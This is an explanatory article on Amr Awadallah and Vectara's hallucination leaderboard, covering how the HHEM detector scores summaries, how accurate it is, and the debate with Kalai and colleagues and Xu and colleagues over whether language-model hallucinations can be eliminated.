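# Amr Awadallah and Vectara on whether language-model hallucinations can be eliminated

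## Awadallah, Vectara and how the company measures hallucination

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting what is likely to come next, using patterns learned from their training text. Their output is nearly always fluent but sometimes false, and a falsehood that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Amr Awadallah, a technology entrepreneur who co-founded Vectara, told The New York Times that language models "will always hallucinate", a remark that IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025) repeats. Vectara sells businesses AI software for searching their own documents and for building agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). It also publishes a widely used ranking of how often different models hallucinate, and it has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells tools for catching hallucinations.

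Awadallah's first start-up, Aptivia, was a search engine for product information. Yahoo bought it and, according to FPV Ventures' *Amr Awadallah*, made him a vice president. In 2008 he co-founded Cloudera, which helped businesses store and analyse large amounts of data, and he spent 11 years there as chief technology officer. He joined Google in November 2019, according to his speaker biography for the HumanX conference, and became vice president of developer relations for Google Cloud. In AI Time Journal's interview *Amr Awadallah, Founder & CEO at Vectara*, he recalls trying an unreleased chatbot at Google, probably the research system Meena (spelled "Mina" in the transcript). Its fluency amazed him, but he then noticed that many of its answers sounded right and were wrong. He thought such errors tolerable in fiction or marketing but serious in a medical diagnosis, a contract or a financial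 statement, and he gives this as his reason for starting Vectara.

Awadallah, Amin Ahmad and Tallat Shafaat founded Vectara in 2020, and Shafaat now runs it, according to a company profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer. A December 2025 press release still named Awadallah as chief executive, but Vectara's *The Enterprise Agent Brief April 2026* (2026) names Shafaat. No dated announcement of the change has been found, nor any statement of Awadallah's present role.

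### Two meanings of hallucination

A short news item from Vectara's first test set shows why the word "hallucination" should be used carefully. Police searching a warehouse near Ashbourne, in England, found plants in "an elaborate grow house" and arrested a man in his late 40s. PaLM, a Google model of the time, produced a summary in which police had found cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000. Neither cannabis nor a price appears in the item. Vectara's staff later confirmed that the plants were cannabis, so that addition is true, but the price has no apparent basis.

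Both additions are hallucinations if the term covers any statement that the source text does not support, but only the price is suspect if it covers only false statements about the world. Vectara uses the source-based definition and tests for factual consistency, which means that the supplied text supports every statement in the output. A summary that repeats an error in its source passes this test. The wider field has not settled on one definition. *HalluLens*, a 2025 benchmark, separates hallucination from factuality and concentrates on output that departs from a model's training data. Hallucination rates from different tests can therefore measure different faults.

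Vectara's choice follows from its business, which depends on grounding, or making a model answer from supplied documents instead of from its training data. Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot how much parental leave she can take. An ungrounded model may have had no training data about her employer, but it will often produce a plausible number anyway. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system first finds the relevant paragraph of the staff handbook, software adds it to the question, and the model answers from both. Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* compares the change to moving from a closed-book exam to an open-book one.

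The search may still return last year's handbook, or the model may have the right paragraph and add a condition that is not in it. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models often add details, misrepresent passages or contradict them outright, even when given a suitable text. Vectara's ranking covers only this second kind of failure. The company reasons that a model in a RAG system summarises what the search returned, so its accuracy in summarising a document should indicate its accuracy in such a system.

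### How the leaderboard works

Nobody can check thousands of summaries by hand each time a new model appears, so Vectara automated the job. Its detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), is named after the late Simon Mark Hughes, who led the work on it and on the ranking. The first version was a small language model with 184 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, its developers started from Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-base, trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then trained it further on summaries. HHEM takes a source text and a summary and scores, from 0 to 1, how well the source supports the summary.

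To test a model, Vectara asks it to summarise each document in a fixed collection without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge. Each summary may be at most a fifth as long as the document. HHEM then scores each summary against its document, and the whole summary counts as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of the model's summaries that count as hallucinated.

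The hallucination rate excludes refusals. A model could keep its rate low by declining every difficult document, so Vectara also publishes an answer rate. Each summary counts at most once, so one with a single unsupported adjective adds as much to the total as one with five invented facts. Longer summaries also give a model more chances to make an error. In the first ranking, the worst performer, PaLM-Chat, averaged 221 words per summary, while GPT-4 averaged 81.

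### The scores since 2023

Vectara published the first results in November 2023, using about a thousand documents. GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.0%, and PaLM-Chat the highest, 27.2%. The documents were easy by later standards. Tamber and colleagues give a median length of about 217 words, and a quarter of the documents had 42 words or fewer. Models soon scored so well that the ranking hardly distinguished the best ones. A copy of the table from August 2025 on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows the leaders between 0.6% and 1%, including Vectara's own Mockingbird-2-Echo at 0.9%.

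The company replaced the collection in late 2025; AI CERTs gives the date as 19 November. The new one holds more than 7,700 documents, some as long as 32,000 tokens (word fragments; roughly 24,000 English words), from fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are what Vectara classes as high-complexity text, for example a reference manual describing how an electronic device starts up. Hallucination rates were much higher on the new collection. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, scored 3.3%, or about 250 faulty summaries if it answered every time. Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 all exceeded 10%. Because the test had changed, the higher rates do not mean that models had got worse. Rates rose with the length and complexity of the document.

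Vectara last updated the project's public page on 11 May 2026, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reproduces that month's scores of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, had no score yet. If HHEM is right, some of the strongest models available half a year after the redesign still put unsupported information into about one summary in ten.

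### How often the detector is wrong

In 2024 Vectara's researchers and academic colleagues built FaithBench, a set of 75 articles, each summarized by ten different models, and had people mark the unsupported passages in the summaries. They made the test deliberately hard by choosing articles on which existing detectors disagreed most, and even the best detectors were right only about half the time.

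Tamber and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Vectara, followed up in 2025 by testing HHEM and its rivals on FaithBench and three other collections. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that the detector flags and the share of sound summaries that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. The table gives their figures for HHEM-2.1-Open, the public version, and for OpenAI's GPT-4o when prompted to act as a judge. Both assessed whole summaries.

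| Test collection | HHEM-2.1-Open | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact (summaries by older models) | 76.6% | 80.4% |
| RAGTruth (summaries only) | 64.4% | 85.1% |
| TofuEval (meeting records) | 69.4% | 81.6% |
| FaithBench | 52.6% | 62.5% |
| Average | 65.8% | 77.4% |

HHEM did well for its size, and its score on FaithBench rose to 66.7% when the researchers first split each summary into separate claims. The FaithBench figures are somewhat unfair to both detectors, because the benchmark's builders used those detectors to pick the difficult articles. The leaderboard now runs on HHEM-2.3, a commercial version that may be better. Still, an average near 66% is low for an instrument used to report differences of a percentage point.

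A little arithmetic shows which way the errors probably push. Let *h* be the true share of hallucinated summaries, *s* the share of those that HHEM catches, and *f* the share of sound summaries that it flags by mistake. Then

reported rate = *s* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*).

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's reported rate is 3.3%, including any false alarms, so *f* must be small, at least for summaries in that model's style. The reported rates don't put a similar limit on how many bad summaries HHEM misses, so they could well be too low. If HHEM caught half of the bad summaries and raised no false alarms, a model with a reported rate of 10% would actually be hallucinating in 20% of its summaries.

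The order of the models is also doubtful. Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten FaithBench models by human labels and compared the result with Vectara's leaderboard. The two rankings disagreed on 16 of the 45 possible pairs of models, while a random order would disagree on 22.5 on average. The comparison is harsh, since the human labels covered only 75 difficult articles and the leaderboard used a much larger and easier set. Still, it suggests that small gaps between models on the leaderboard mean little.

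Their proposed improvement, FaithJudge, gives a large language model the article, other summaries of it and the human annotations on those summaries, then asks it to judge a new summary. With OpenAI's o3-mini as judge, it reached 84% balanced accuracy on FaithBench and reduced the 16 reversed pairs to six. It needs human-annotated summaries of the same article, so it cannot simply replace HHEM on 7,700 new documents. FaithJudge also produces far higher hallucination rates. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists o3-mini at 12.52%, compared with 0.8% on the old leaderboard. Part of that gap comes from the material, because FaithJudge covers question answering and other tasks besides summaries, and its designers dropped many of the sources on which no model had hallucinated. But a fifteenfold difference for one model shows how much a "hallucination rate" depends on the choice of documents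 and judge.

### Harmless additions and the narrow task

Even a perfect detector would not settle which additions should count as hallucinations. The question became pressing in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3% on the old leaderboard, against 3.9% for DeepSeek's earlier V3. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* describes how the company's staff looked for the cause. When they fed R1's intermediate steps to V3, V3's rate fell slightly, to 3.3%, and when they told V3 to think step by step, it fell to 1.5%. Reasoning itself did not seem to be the cause, and Ofer Mendelevitch of Vectara told Semafor, in *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*, that the model's later fine-tuning was the more likely one.

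The staff then read the summaries. Given a short text about the television programme *Weekly Idol*, R1 had called it a South Korean show, which is true, but the text did not mention the country. FaithBench's annotators class an addition as "benign" if the source does not support it but common knowledge does and a reader would accept it. Vectara asked five people to judge both models' summaries of 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. Of these, 33 of R1's and seven of V3's were benign, leaving 13 harmful cases for R1 and 12 for V3.

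Because HHEM's disagreements determined the sample, these numbers do not measure how often either model misleads people overall. But true statements that nobody had asked for contributed heavily to R1's poor score. Vectara presents HHEM's sensitivity to such statements as a strength, and for some customers it is. A lawyer who asks what a contract contains does not want general knowledge mixed in, and the prompt forbids it. Someone choosing a model for everyday research would care more about the harmful cases, which the headline rate does not separate from the harmless ones.

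The task is narrow in other ways. The model is given every document, so the task does not test the search half of a RAG system, which is where the wrong handbook comes from. It also leaves out questions that a model answers from memory, though many people use chatbots this way. Nor does it measure the quality of a summary. Tamber and colleagues concede that a model could avoid hallucination by copying parts of the article. A dull or lopsided summary is not penalized as long as the source supports it.

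Outsiders can do little to check the current scores. In 2023 Vectara published the detector, its test documents and the models' summaries. It now keeps the documents private, which prevents developers from training their models on the test, and it scores the summaries with a version of HHEM that it sells.

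## Why Awadallah says language models will always hallucinate

Awadallah's best-known statement on hallucination is that language models will always do it, but two years earlier he had expected good solutions within about 18 months. He has since said that models will keep making things up because they cannot store all of their training text and because they choose words by probability. He and his colleagues also argue that even a low error rate is too high for banks, hospitals and law firms, and for agents that work in many steps.

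### His statements since 2023

Vectara was optimistic early on. On 2 May 2023, Ofer Mendelevitch wrote in the company's *Avoiding hallucinations in LLM-powered Applications* that its form of grounding "can all but eliminate hallucinations". As an example, he asked GPT-4 who owned Silicon Valley Bank, which had collapsed that March. GPT-4 gave an outdated answer from its training data, SVB Financial Group. When Mendelevitch added a few sentences of recent news to the question, it named First Citizens, the bank that had taken over the branches.

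Awadallah was just as hopeful on a podcast released in November 2023. He predicted that the problems of hallucination, bias and copyright would all "be solved by the end of next year", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Amr Awadallah on AI development timeline*. He thought copyright might take a little longer, but he expected "very very good solutions" for hallucination in about a year and a half. That timing suggests he recorded the interview in mid-2023 and meant the end of 2024.

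His tone was different on 6 November 2023, when The New York Times reported the first leaderboard results. The models had been given all the facts they needed and still added false information, which Awadallah called "a fundamental problem". According to the article, which DT Next reprinted as *Beware*, he and Simon Hughes wanted people to be wary of chatbots, including the service that Vectara sells. In April 2024 he told Scientific American that models fill in what they cannot recall, and he made a similar point to Nature in January 2025.

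In March 2025, Awadallah said in The Stack Overflow Podcast's *How do you fact-check an AI?* (2025) that hallucination rates for grounded models would level off at around 0.5%, and he doubted that anyone would get below that. In May he told The New York Times, "Despite our best efforts, they will always hallucinate." He added, "That will never go away," as reprinted in The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse*.

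A few weeks later he attached a condition when Ksenia Se, who interviewed him for the newsletter Turing Post, asked whether hallucinations could be eliminated completely. "Not with the current transformer architecture", he replied, referring to the neural-network design that today's language models use. The interview is undated, but he mentions that Vectara had released its correction tool about four weeks earlier, which suggests June 2025. On 22 June another podcast, Eye On A.I., published an interview with him under a title about Vectara's mission to make AI "Hallucination-Free". The show notes for the episode, *#264 Amr Awadallah* (2025), credit his team with "solving" the problem.

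Some of these statements conflict less than they seem to, because Awadallah distinguishes between a model and the software around it. When the Stack Overflow host asked whether Vectara had reached zero hallucinations, he said no. He explained that the model still produces them and the company's software catches them. If that software works, a business could receive output nearly free of hallucinations even though the model never stops producing them.

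Awadallah's 2023 prediction is harder to defend. He predicted "very very good solutions", which need not mean perfect ones, but in May 2025, some months after the probable deadline, he said that language models "still fall distressingly short" of the accuracy that regulated industries require.

His answer to Se is also a better guide to his position than the line in The New York Times, because it includes his reason and what would change his mind. He thinks an architecture that did not work by probability might not hallucinate, but he had not seen one. He considers symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, more accurate but extremely hard to scale. In the same conversation, he predicted artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system better than any human in any domain, within about five years. That is compatible with his forecast that hallucinations will persist, since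 a system could outperform the best doctors and still sometimes invent a symptom.

### Too much text for the space

A language model's training text contains far more information than its parameters can hold. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, Awadallah argues that this makes data compression inevitable. Training preserves the patterns of the text but loses many of its details. When a question calls for a lost detail, the model produces something that fits the pattern. Awadallah says that models that cannot recall everything exactly "make up stuff and fill in the blanks".

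Some rough numbers show how severe the compression is. Suppose developers train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text:

15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 70,000,000,000 ≈ 214 tokens per parameter.

That is about 160 English words, or one long paragraph, for each parameter. The parameters take up 140 gigabytes if each needs two bytes, while the text takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. Even if a compression program could shrink the text to a tenth of its size without losing anything, the resulting 6 terabytes would still be about 43 times the size of the parameters.

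The loss is uneven because the training data repeats some facts far more often than others. The capital of France appears many thousands of times, and the birthday of a minor official perhaps once. A model can therefore be reliable on common knowledge and poor on rare details.

This explains well why a model lacks many facts, but not why it invents them, since a person who has forgotten a birthday can say so. The argument also needs the premise that training pushes models to answer anyway. Dilek Hakkani-Tür, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, makes this point in the same article, saying that developers build language models to always produce an answer, even on topics missing from their training data. In the conference slides *Why do LLMs Hallucinate?*, Mendelevitch (2023) likewise notes that most models are not trained to say "I don't know".

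Awadallah accepts this premise too. On the Stack Overflow podcast he said that developers reward consumer models for being know-it-alls, because a model that often admits ignorance looks bad. He compared this to a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers, where a student who doesn't know the answer guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) made much the same comparison. But developers can change what they reward, as Awadallah says Vectara has done with its own model, so compression alone cannot make hallucination permanent.

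Compression also has little to do with the errors on Vectara's leaderboard. PaLM did not need to recall anything when it added a price to the story of the Ashbourne warehouse, because it had been given the whole news item. Compression accounts for mistakes a model makes from memory, so Awadallah relies on his second reason, probability, to explain mistakes it makes when given the source text.

### The 98% figure

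In January 2025, Awadallah told Nature that language models compress their training data and can reconstruct "almost 98% of what they have been trained on", but that in the remaining 2% "they might go completely off". Price (2025) reproduces the passage in *AI Hallucinations Can’t Be Stopped*. The passage includes no study or calculation to support the estimate.

The 98% figure cannot mean word-for-word recall, at least for a model like the one above, because 98% of 60 terabytes is far too much to store in 140 gigabytes, as Awadallah's own argument implies. If he meant that models get 98% of factual questions right, OpenAI's tests from the same year are evidence against it. On SimpleQA, a set of general questions, its o3 model hallucinated 51% of the time and o4-mini 79%, as The Star reports. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, the rates were 33% and 48%. Neither test samples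 the training text evenly, so they do not measure what he described, but the results make 98% hard to accept as a measure of factual recall.

He may have been thinking of the leaderboard, where leading models then made errors in 1% or 2% of summaries. The leaderboard does not test memory, though, so its error rates measure something different. The figure is best read as a loose claim that models remember a surprising amount.

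### Why he rejects larger models

If lack of space causes hallucinations, adding parameters should help, and the Nature article reports that larger models with longer training do tend to hallucinate less. Awadallah objected in Scientific American in April 2024 that models already ran at the edge of available computing capacity, and that larger ones would be slower, more expensive and worse for the environment.

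These are reasons not to build a much larger model, but they don't show that such a model would still hallucinate. They also weaken as computing gets cheaper. By 2025 AI companies had used nearly all the English text on the internet, according to The Star. If parameters keep multiplying while the supply of text grows slowly, models will have fewer tokens per parameter and compress less. A larger model would still lack information about events after its training and documents its developers never had, such as a company's staff handbook. That gap matters more to Vectara's customers than the detail lost in compression.

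Awadallah is equally doubtful about putting everything into the prompt. Newer models accept very long inputs, so some people have concluded they no longer need a search system to select the relevant passages. He told Se that models can find one or two facts in a long text but struggle to find many at once, and that they give too little weight to the middle. Irrelevant material can make them hallucinate more. Long prompts are also expensive, because by his account doubling the number of words quadruples the computation. His preferred design, which he described to AI Time Journal, separates "thinking" from "knowledge", with the model reasoning and another system supplying the facts.

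### Probability and the half-percent floor

Mendelevitch explained in a May 2023 post how a model works by probability. When a sentence has reached the word "went", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, such as 0.12 to "home", 0.08 to "eating" and 0.00001 to "mouse". The software picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sentence and repeats the process. A poor choice is always possible, and a long answer involves hundreds of choices. Awadallah argues that developers can train a model to stick to the supplied facts, but that "every now and then there will still be something off".

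Random selection is only part of the problem. Even if developers set the software to take the most probable word every time, the answer may still be false because, as Mendelevitch notes, "highly probable" does not necessarily mean true. More fundamentally, the probabilities come from patterns in text and do not match the truth exactly.

That supports the claim that errors will never reach zero, but not a floor of 0.5%. A system that works by probability could have an error rate of one in 200 or one in 200 million. Awadallah does not say how he derived his figure. He seems to have extrapolated from the leaderboard, where the best models then scored 0.8% or 0.9%, and he told Se that progress seemed to be plateauing.

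Vectara's later results don't settle whether he is right. The lowest hallucination rate on the old documents fell to 0.6%, close to his limit, but no model came near that on the harder collection that replaced them. If there is a minimum rate, it depends on how hard the documents are.

Awadallah also misstated what the scores measure. On the Stack Overflow podcast, he said a 5% hallucination rate means that one token in 20 might be wrong. The leaderboard counts faulty summaries, so a 5% rate means one faulty summary in 20. One wrong token in 20 would mean about five wrong tokens in every 81-word summary, the average length for GPT-4 in the first ranking.

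### Small errors in long tasks

Vectara's staff have made the case in less absolute terms. In their January 2026 forecast for the year, Vectara's *2026*, Eva Nahari and Ofer Mendelevitch describe hallucinations as "receding, but not disappearing". They cite the new leaderboard as evidence, which is odd because its harder documents had pushed the rates up. The falling rates on the old leaderboard are better evidence for their claim.

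Their main addition concerns agents. An agent may call on a language model many times in one task, for example to interpret a request, choose a database, read the result and draft a reply. Nahari and Mendelevitch warn that hallucinations compound as a result. If each step has a probability *p* of error, and errors at different steps are independent, the probability of at least one error in *n* steps is

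1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With an error rate of 2% per step, the chance of at least one error in ten steps is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. With 50 steps it is 64%. Even at Awadallah's supposed floor of 0.5%, about 5% of ten-step runs and 22% of 50-step runs would contain an error.

In a real agent, one misunderstanding can cause errors at several steps, so mistakes may cluster in fewer runs than they would if errors were independent, as in the formula. Those runs may go badly wrong. But a later step can also expose an earlier mistake, as when a program fails its test and the agent rewrites it, and some errors make no difference to the result. The 18% is the share of runs with at least one mistake, so the share that fail could be much lower.

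Extra steps don't always add errors, either. DeepSeek's V3 hallucinated less when Vectara told it to think step by step. Intermediate reasoning is different from a chain of actions, but the result is a reason to measure an agent's errors over whole tasks instead of estimating them by compounding a summarization score over many steps.

### Trust and regulation

Awadallah considers an error rate of 0.5% "amazing" for consumer applications but unacceptable in medicine, law, factory equipment maintenance and government investigations that could lead to an arrest. His remark that models fall "distressingly short" in finance, health care and law also served to promote a Vectara product. It comes from the company's announcement of its correction tool on 13 May 2025, which CIO Dive covered.

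He is not consistent about what would be good enough. He told Se that people could live with errors in 0.5% of cases if software reliably marked the doubtful sentence for a human to review. He considers the same rate unacceptable when nobody knows which sentences are wrong. A year earlier, in SiliconANGLE's *Navigating AI in regulated industries* (2024), he had said that a customer who insisted on 100% accuracy might get answers to only 60 questions out of 100. The numbers were illustrative, but the remark implies that a system can avoid errors by leaving some questions unanswered.

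Unmarked errors are dangerous partly because they look like the rest of a chatbot's writing. In April 2025 an AI support agent for Cursor, a programming tool, told customers they could no longer use Cursor on more than one computer. The company had no such rule, and some customers had cancelled their accounts before its chief executive corrected the mistake. A year later, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported that grounding had begun to improve accuracy, though not to 100%, and that chatbots still encouraged people to assume that polished answers were correct.

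Businesses in regulated industries must also be able to account for their decisions. Awadallah argued in 2024 that language models used there need to provide explanations, and Vectara's own system links each sentence of an answer to the passage behind it. These links can also help readers catch errors in the source. He often cites the time Google's AI search advised someone to glue the cheese to a pizza. The advice came from a joke on Reddit, though people took it for a hallucination. A check for factual consistency would have passed it because it matched its source, but a reader who could see that source would have recognized the joke.

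Nahari and Mendelevitch extend the point to agents. They write that companies should record what each agent was trying to do, because otherwise the companies will struggle to fix its failures or explain them to regulators. They also expected regulation to keep lagging, "at least in the US", and companies to fill the gap with internal policies and AI guidelines. They present this forecast partly as a hope, and it fits Vectara's business, since a company that has to monitor its own AI is likely to buy tools for doing so.

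Awadallah has said less about regulation. AI and the Future of Work's *Amr Awadallah, CEO of Vectara and co-founder of Cloudera, discusses the future* lists it among the topics of his 2023 podcast interview. In one answer about deliberate manipulation, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Amr Awadallah on AI propaganda*, he compared propaganda to computer viruses, which are illegal but common, and wanted rules first and then technology to catch what the rules fail to prevent. He imagined a display that would show, as someone spoke, the probability that the speaker was trying to manipulate the listener. He named no law in that answer, and none of his statements above endorses one. CIO Dive's report on the correction tool mentions the European Union's AI Act, but the comment is the reporter's.

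## Whether hallucination can be avoided, and where the two sides part

In September 2025, Kalai and two colleagues at OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, published a reply to the view that hallucination is inevitable. They cited as examples of that view the Nature and Scientific American articles in which Awadallah had explained why chatbots make things up. They agree with him that the first stage of training leads to errors, but they argue that a finished model need not state a guess as fact, because it can say "I don't know".

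### Why training produces errors

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to make it more useful, often by rewarding responses that people rate highly or that score well on tests.

Kalai and Vempala studied the first stage in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). One of their examples is the claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a good predictor of text must treat them as likely. But no rule determines who ate what, so nearly all such sentences that a model generates itself will be false.

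Kalai and Vempala's proof depends on calibration, meaning that a model's probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, so a base model must assign some probability to facts missing from its training data. It cannot distinguish those facts from the far more numerous falsehoods that look like them, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the data is a standard estimate of how much is missing. The proof shows that a calibrated model hallucinates arbitrary facts at close to that rate or higher.

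In this result, the training data is the only standard of truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates in this framework if it produces any statement that is not in Wikipedia. The definition is close to Vectara's, but it uses all the training data instead of a single document.

The 2025 paper generalizes the proof by comparing writing with a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements in this test are valid and half are random errors. The model's own probabilities do the sorting, with any statement above a certain threshold counted as valid. The bound is

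*err* ≥ 2 × *err*ᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here *err* is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and *err*ᵢᵢᵥ is the share of statements it misclassifies as valid or invalid ("IIV" stands for "Is it valid?"). |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid statements and possible errors, and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the threshold. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. If a calibrated model misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays, at least about 20% of the birthdays it generates will be wrong.

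For arbitrary facts, the paper gives a second bound that depends on how many of them appear only once:

*err* ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

*N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them whose question is answered only once in the data, and *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. Suppose the data contains a billion birthday statements and 20% of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. The second term is then 2/364, or about 0.5%, and the third is also about 0.5%, so a calibrated base model would get at least 19% of birthdays wrong.

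For example, Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, telling the model to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

These bounds complement Awadallah's compression argument but do not depend on it. They would apply even to a model with unlimited space, because the missing facts were never in its data. They also do not depend on the transformer design or on producing one word at a time, so a new design trained to match the distribution of text would face the same bounds. That counts against his suggestion that a different architecture might remove the problem.

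### Abstention and the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to anything else. It never hallucinates. This is consistent with the bound because the program isn't designed to reproduce the distribution of text. Post-training can also move a language model away from calibration, as it did with GPT-4.

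They blame the tests for the guessing that remains after post-training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing, as Awadallah's multiple-choice exam does. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) also pointed to commercial pressure, reporting that AI companies could do more to limit hallucinations but were putting speed and scale first.

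The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which does not fit its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure should abstain, since answering would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. One that is 80% sure should answer, for an average gain of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

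Many exams for people have used such penalties, and hallucination researchers have studied them. Kalai and colleagues want them in the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. They argue that a few specialized hallucination tests will have little effect as long as hundreds of prominent benchmarks reward guessing.

The rule is also relevant to Awadallah's supposed floor of 0.5%. To limit errors to one answer in 200, a test could set *t* at 0.995, which means deducting 199 points for each error. A model with accurate confidence estimates would then answer only when it was more than 99.5% sure, and fewer than 0.5% of its answers would be wrong. A higher threshold would reduce the error rate further, but the model might answer very few questions, and it would need to distinguish 99.5% confidence from 98%. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing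 models can adjust their behaviour to a threshold this way.

### The impossibility proof

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach the opposite conclusion by a different argument. They define hallucination as any failure to match a "ground truth" function, which assigns one correct output to every possible input. They prove that every language model fails to match some computable function, meaning one that a program could calculate.

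The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. In a table, each row is a model from some list and each column is a possible question. The correct answer to the first question is defined to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second from the second model's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question must also differ from the answers of all earlier models in the list, every model gets infinitely many wrong.

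Xu and colleagues' result holds for any architecture, training data or prompt, but they choose the correct answers specifically to contradict the models. They show that, for any given model, some possible set of correct answers would make it wrong, and the questions it gets wrong need not include any that people ask. Failing on infinitely many questions also doesn't mean failing often. A model that failed only on questions more than a million words long would fail on infinitely many, and no user would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title.

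Xu and colleagues also give examples of real tasks that are too hard for current models. One is listing every string of a given length that uses only two letters. There are 1,048,576 such strings of length 20, and the number doubles each time the length increases by one. But a model could recognize that the list is too long and decline to write it.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Scientific American that the proof appeared correct but was too broad to explain why particular hallucinations happen. He added that models also hallucinate on simple requests. Asking for Kalai's birthday is one example, since giving a date requires hardly any computation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover errors on problems within a model's abilities. Those errors include most of the ones that concern Vectara's customers.

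They also acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Their main theorem does not apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge, because such a model has information about the truth beyond its training examples. They do not think combining several models is enough, since the combination is in effect one larger model. By the same reasoning, the theorem would still apply to a model whose answers are checked by a second program, unless that program brought in new information, such as a reliable database.

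### Whether the two sides mean the same thing

The disagreement is partly about what "eliminate" means. If it means that a model will never produce a false statement, Awadallah is almost certainly right about current language models. Kalai and Vempala themselves note that a model that gives every string of words some probability will occasionally hallucinate. They say that the rate is what matters, and that a small enough probability is unimportant. In OpenAI's post about the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues write that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain.

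Their claim is therefore about confident errors. A chatbot that says it does not know someone's birthday has failed to answer but has not hallucinated. Awadallah accepts the distinction in practice, since he has said a customer who wanted perfect accuracy might have to accept fewer answers.

The two sides also mean different things by "model." When Awadallah says that models will "always" hallucinate, he means the language model without the software around it. Kalai and colleagues offer as a counterexample a program that combines a database with a calculator, which he would probably regard as the kind of system he recommends. The program shows that a machine can answer some questions without hallucinating, but not that a general-purpose chatbot can.

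The two sides disagree about where the remedy should come from. Kalai and colleagues expect better tests to lead developers to train models that decline to answer when unsure. Awadallah expects the errors to persist and sells tools to catch them. OpenAI has a commercial interest too, because customers are more likely to buy a model if they think its developer can fix its faults.

### Errors about a text in the prompt

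None of these arguments explains Vectara's leaderboard well. Rare facts and compression matter only when a model answers from memory. Kalai and Vempala see "no clear statistical argument" that models must hallucinate about a supplied text, because a system that can compare the output with the source can filter out the mistakes.

That weakens the case for inevitability, but it supports Vectara's remedy of checking a model's output against the source. The difficulty is practical, because a filter works only as well as its detector, and the public version of HHEM is often wrong.

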